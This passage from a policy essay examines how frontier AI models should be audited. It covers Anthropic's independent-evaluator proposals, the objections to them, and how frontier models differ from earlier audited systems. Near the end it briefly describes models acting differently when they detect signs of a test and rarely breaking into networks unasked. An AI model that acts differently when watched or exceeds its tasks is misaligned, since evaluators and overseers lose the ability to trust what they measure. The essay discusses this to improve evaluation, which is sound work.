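The plan would also let the government block risky training. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give assessors time they seldom have now. Amodei opposes a general pause because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Anthropic had made more detailed proposals for choosing assessors in June. The plan in Anthropic (2026) would require developers of the most capable models to test them, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that at least one qualified independent evaluator should publish a review of each developer's evaluations and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators would be barred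 from having financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient one.

If somebody else assigned assessors, a company couldn't replace a critical one with a gentler one, which the EU, New York City and Illinois laws all allow. This would help equally with an audit of a paper scorecard. The benefit would depend heavily on who assigned the assessors, since an industry body might favour lenient ones too.

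Embedded evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff may come to see problems as the staff do, and they may hesitate to publish findings that would end their access. Evaluators also need a right to publish without the company's approval, or the public will learn only what the company allows.

### Objections to the plan

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Established developers can afford audits and evaluators more easily than new ones, and a limit on the speed of progress could protect whoever is ahead.

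The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A speed limit could well preserve Anthropic's lead. Outside testing is less obviously self-serving, particularly if the company can't choose its tester, and a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would spare small developers the cost. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at the details, but the audits could still be useful.

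Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf favours regulation, agreeing that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. On this view, evaluators whom Anthropic invited and could dismiss are a poor substitute for a public authority with its own powers.

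Amodei has also moved towards supporting government oversight, arguing in June that transparency laws were no longer enough and that regulators should treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft, which must pass technical tests. The obvious US body to run such tests is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make CAISI evaluate models before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the agency missed its deadline, so understaffing at CAISI would not hold up releases.

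The institute also questions the proposal's reliance on private assessors, who would have to build a new industry. It suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. The workload looks manageable. If five developers each released four models a year and each evaluation took one team four weeks, a government agency would need 80 team-weeks a year, or two full-time teams. It would need more when several companies released models in the same month, and would have to compete with them for staff.

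Federal legislation could also remove the audits that states have already required. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict. For outside assessors, a fair comparison of federal and state rules would have to include whether the federal rules kept a yearly audit and gave the auditor access to the model.

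### How frontier models differ from earlier audited systems

An auditor can make a reasonable list of what might go wrong with a tool that only ranks job applicants or predicts loan repayment. But a frontier model can write software, discuss symptoms and operate a computer, and customers keep finding new uses for it, so no list of tests will cover them all. Illinois law makes the task manageable by concentrating on a few kinds of catastrophe, so an audit under it could miss that a model gives women worse career advice than men.

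Auditors of frontier models also have few outcomes to study. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, and an employer knows whom its tool selected. But nobody has a large set of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a failure rate, and waiting for one would be unacceptable. Assessors instead test whether a model has the abilities that a catastrophe would require.

Showing that a model can do something is easier than measuring a selection rate, because a single success proves it. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, 30 attempts at the institute's network would cost roughly $5,000. A run of failures is harder to interpret, because another assessor might succeed with better instructions or software.

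A model's ability to do something also differs from its tendency to do it. A model that can break into a network might do so only when told to, or might do it unasked once in 100,000 tasks. At that rate, an assessor running 3,000 tests would have only about a 3% chance of seeing an unasked break-in.

Models can also respond to signs that they are being tested, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient temptation. This difficulty comes from learned representations, because a model may have learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone writing a rule for it. A scorecard with fixed points, by contrast, gives an applicant the same score whether or not an auditor is present. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help if they can study records of how staff use a model in their work, since those records contain no artificial test.

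Other differences make a frontier model easier to assess than a recommender. An assessor can invent conversations and run thousands of them, whereas someone studying a recommender needs records of what real people saw, which raises privacy problems. The weights of a released model version can also stay fixed, while a recommender may keep learning from its users. If the developer saves each version, a second assessor can repeat a disputed test a year later. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, but its audit provision doesn't require them to keep the model.

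Developers also replace their models quickly. Suppose a company releases a new model every three months and an auditor reviews all of 2028. By the time the auditor's report comes out in spring 2029, the company may have replaced all four models the report covers. The findings about staff and procedures could still be useful, but findings about a particular model would come too late for most of that model's users.

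Assessors can deal with this by testing each important release and auditing the company's procedures once a year. The Illinois law partly separates these tasks. It requires a transparency report with every new or substantially modified model and, by default, a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. However, it requires an outsider only for the yearly audit.
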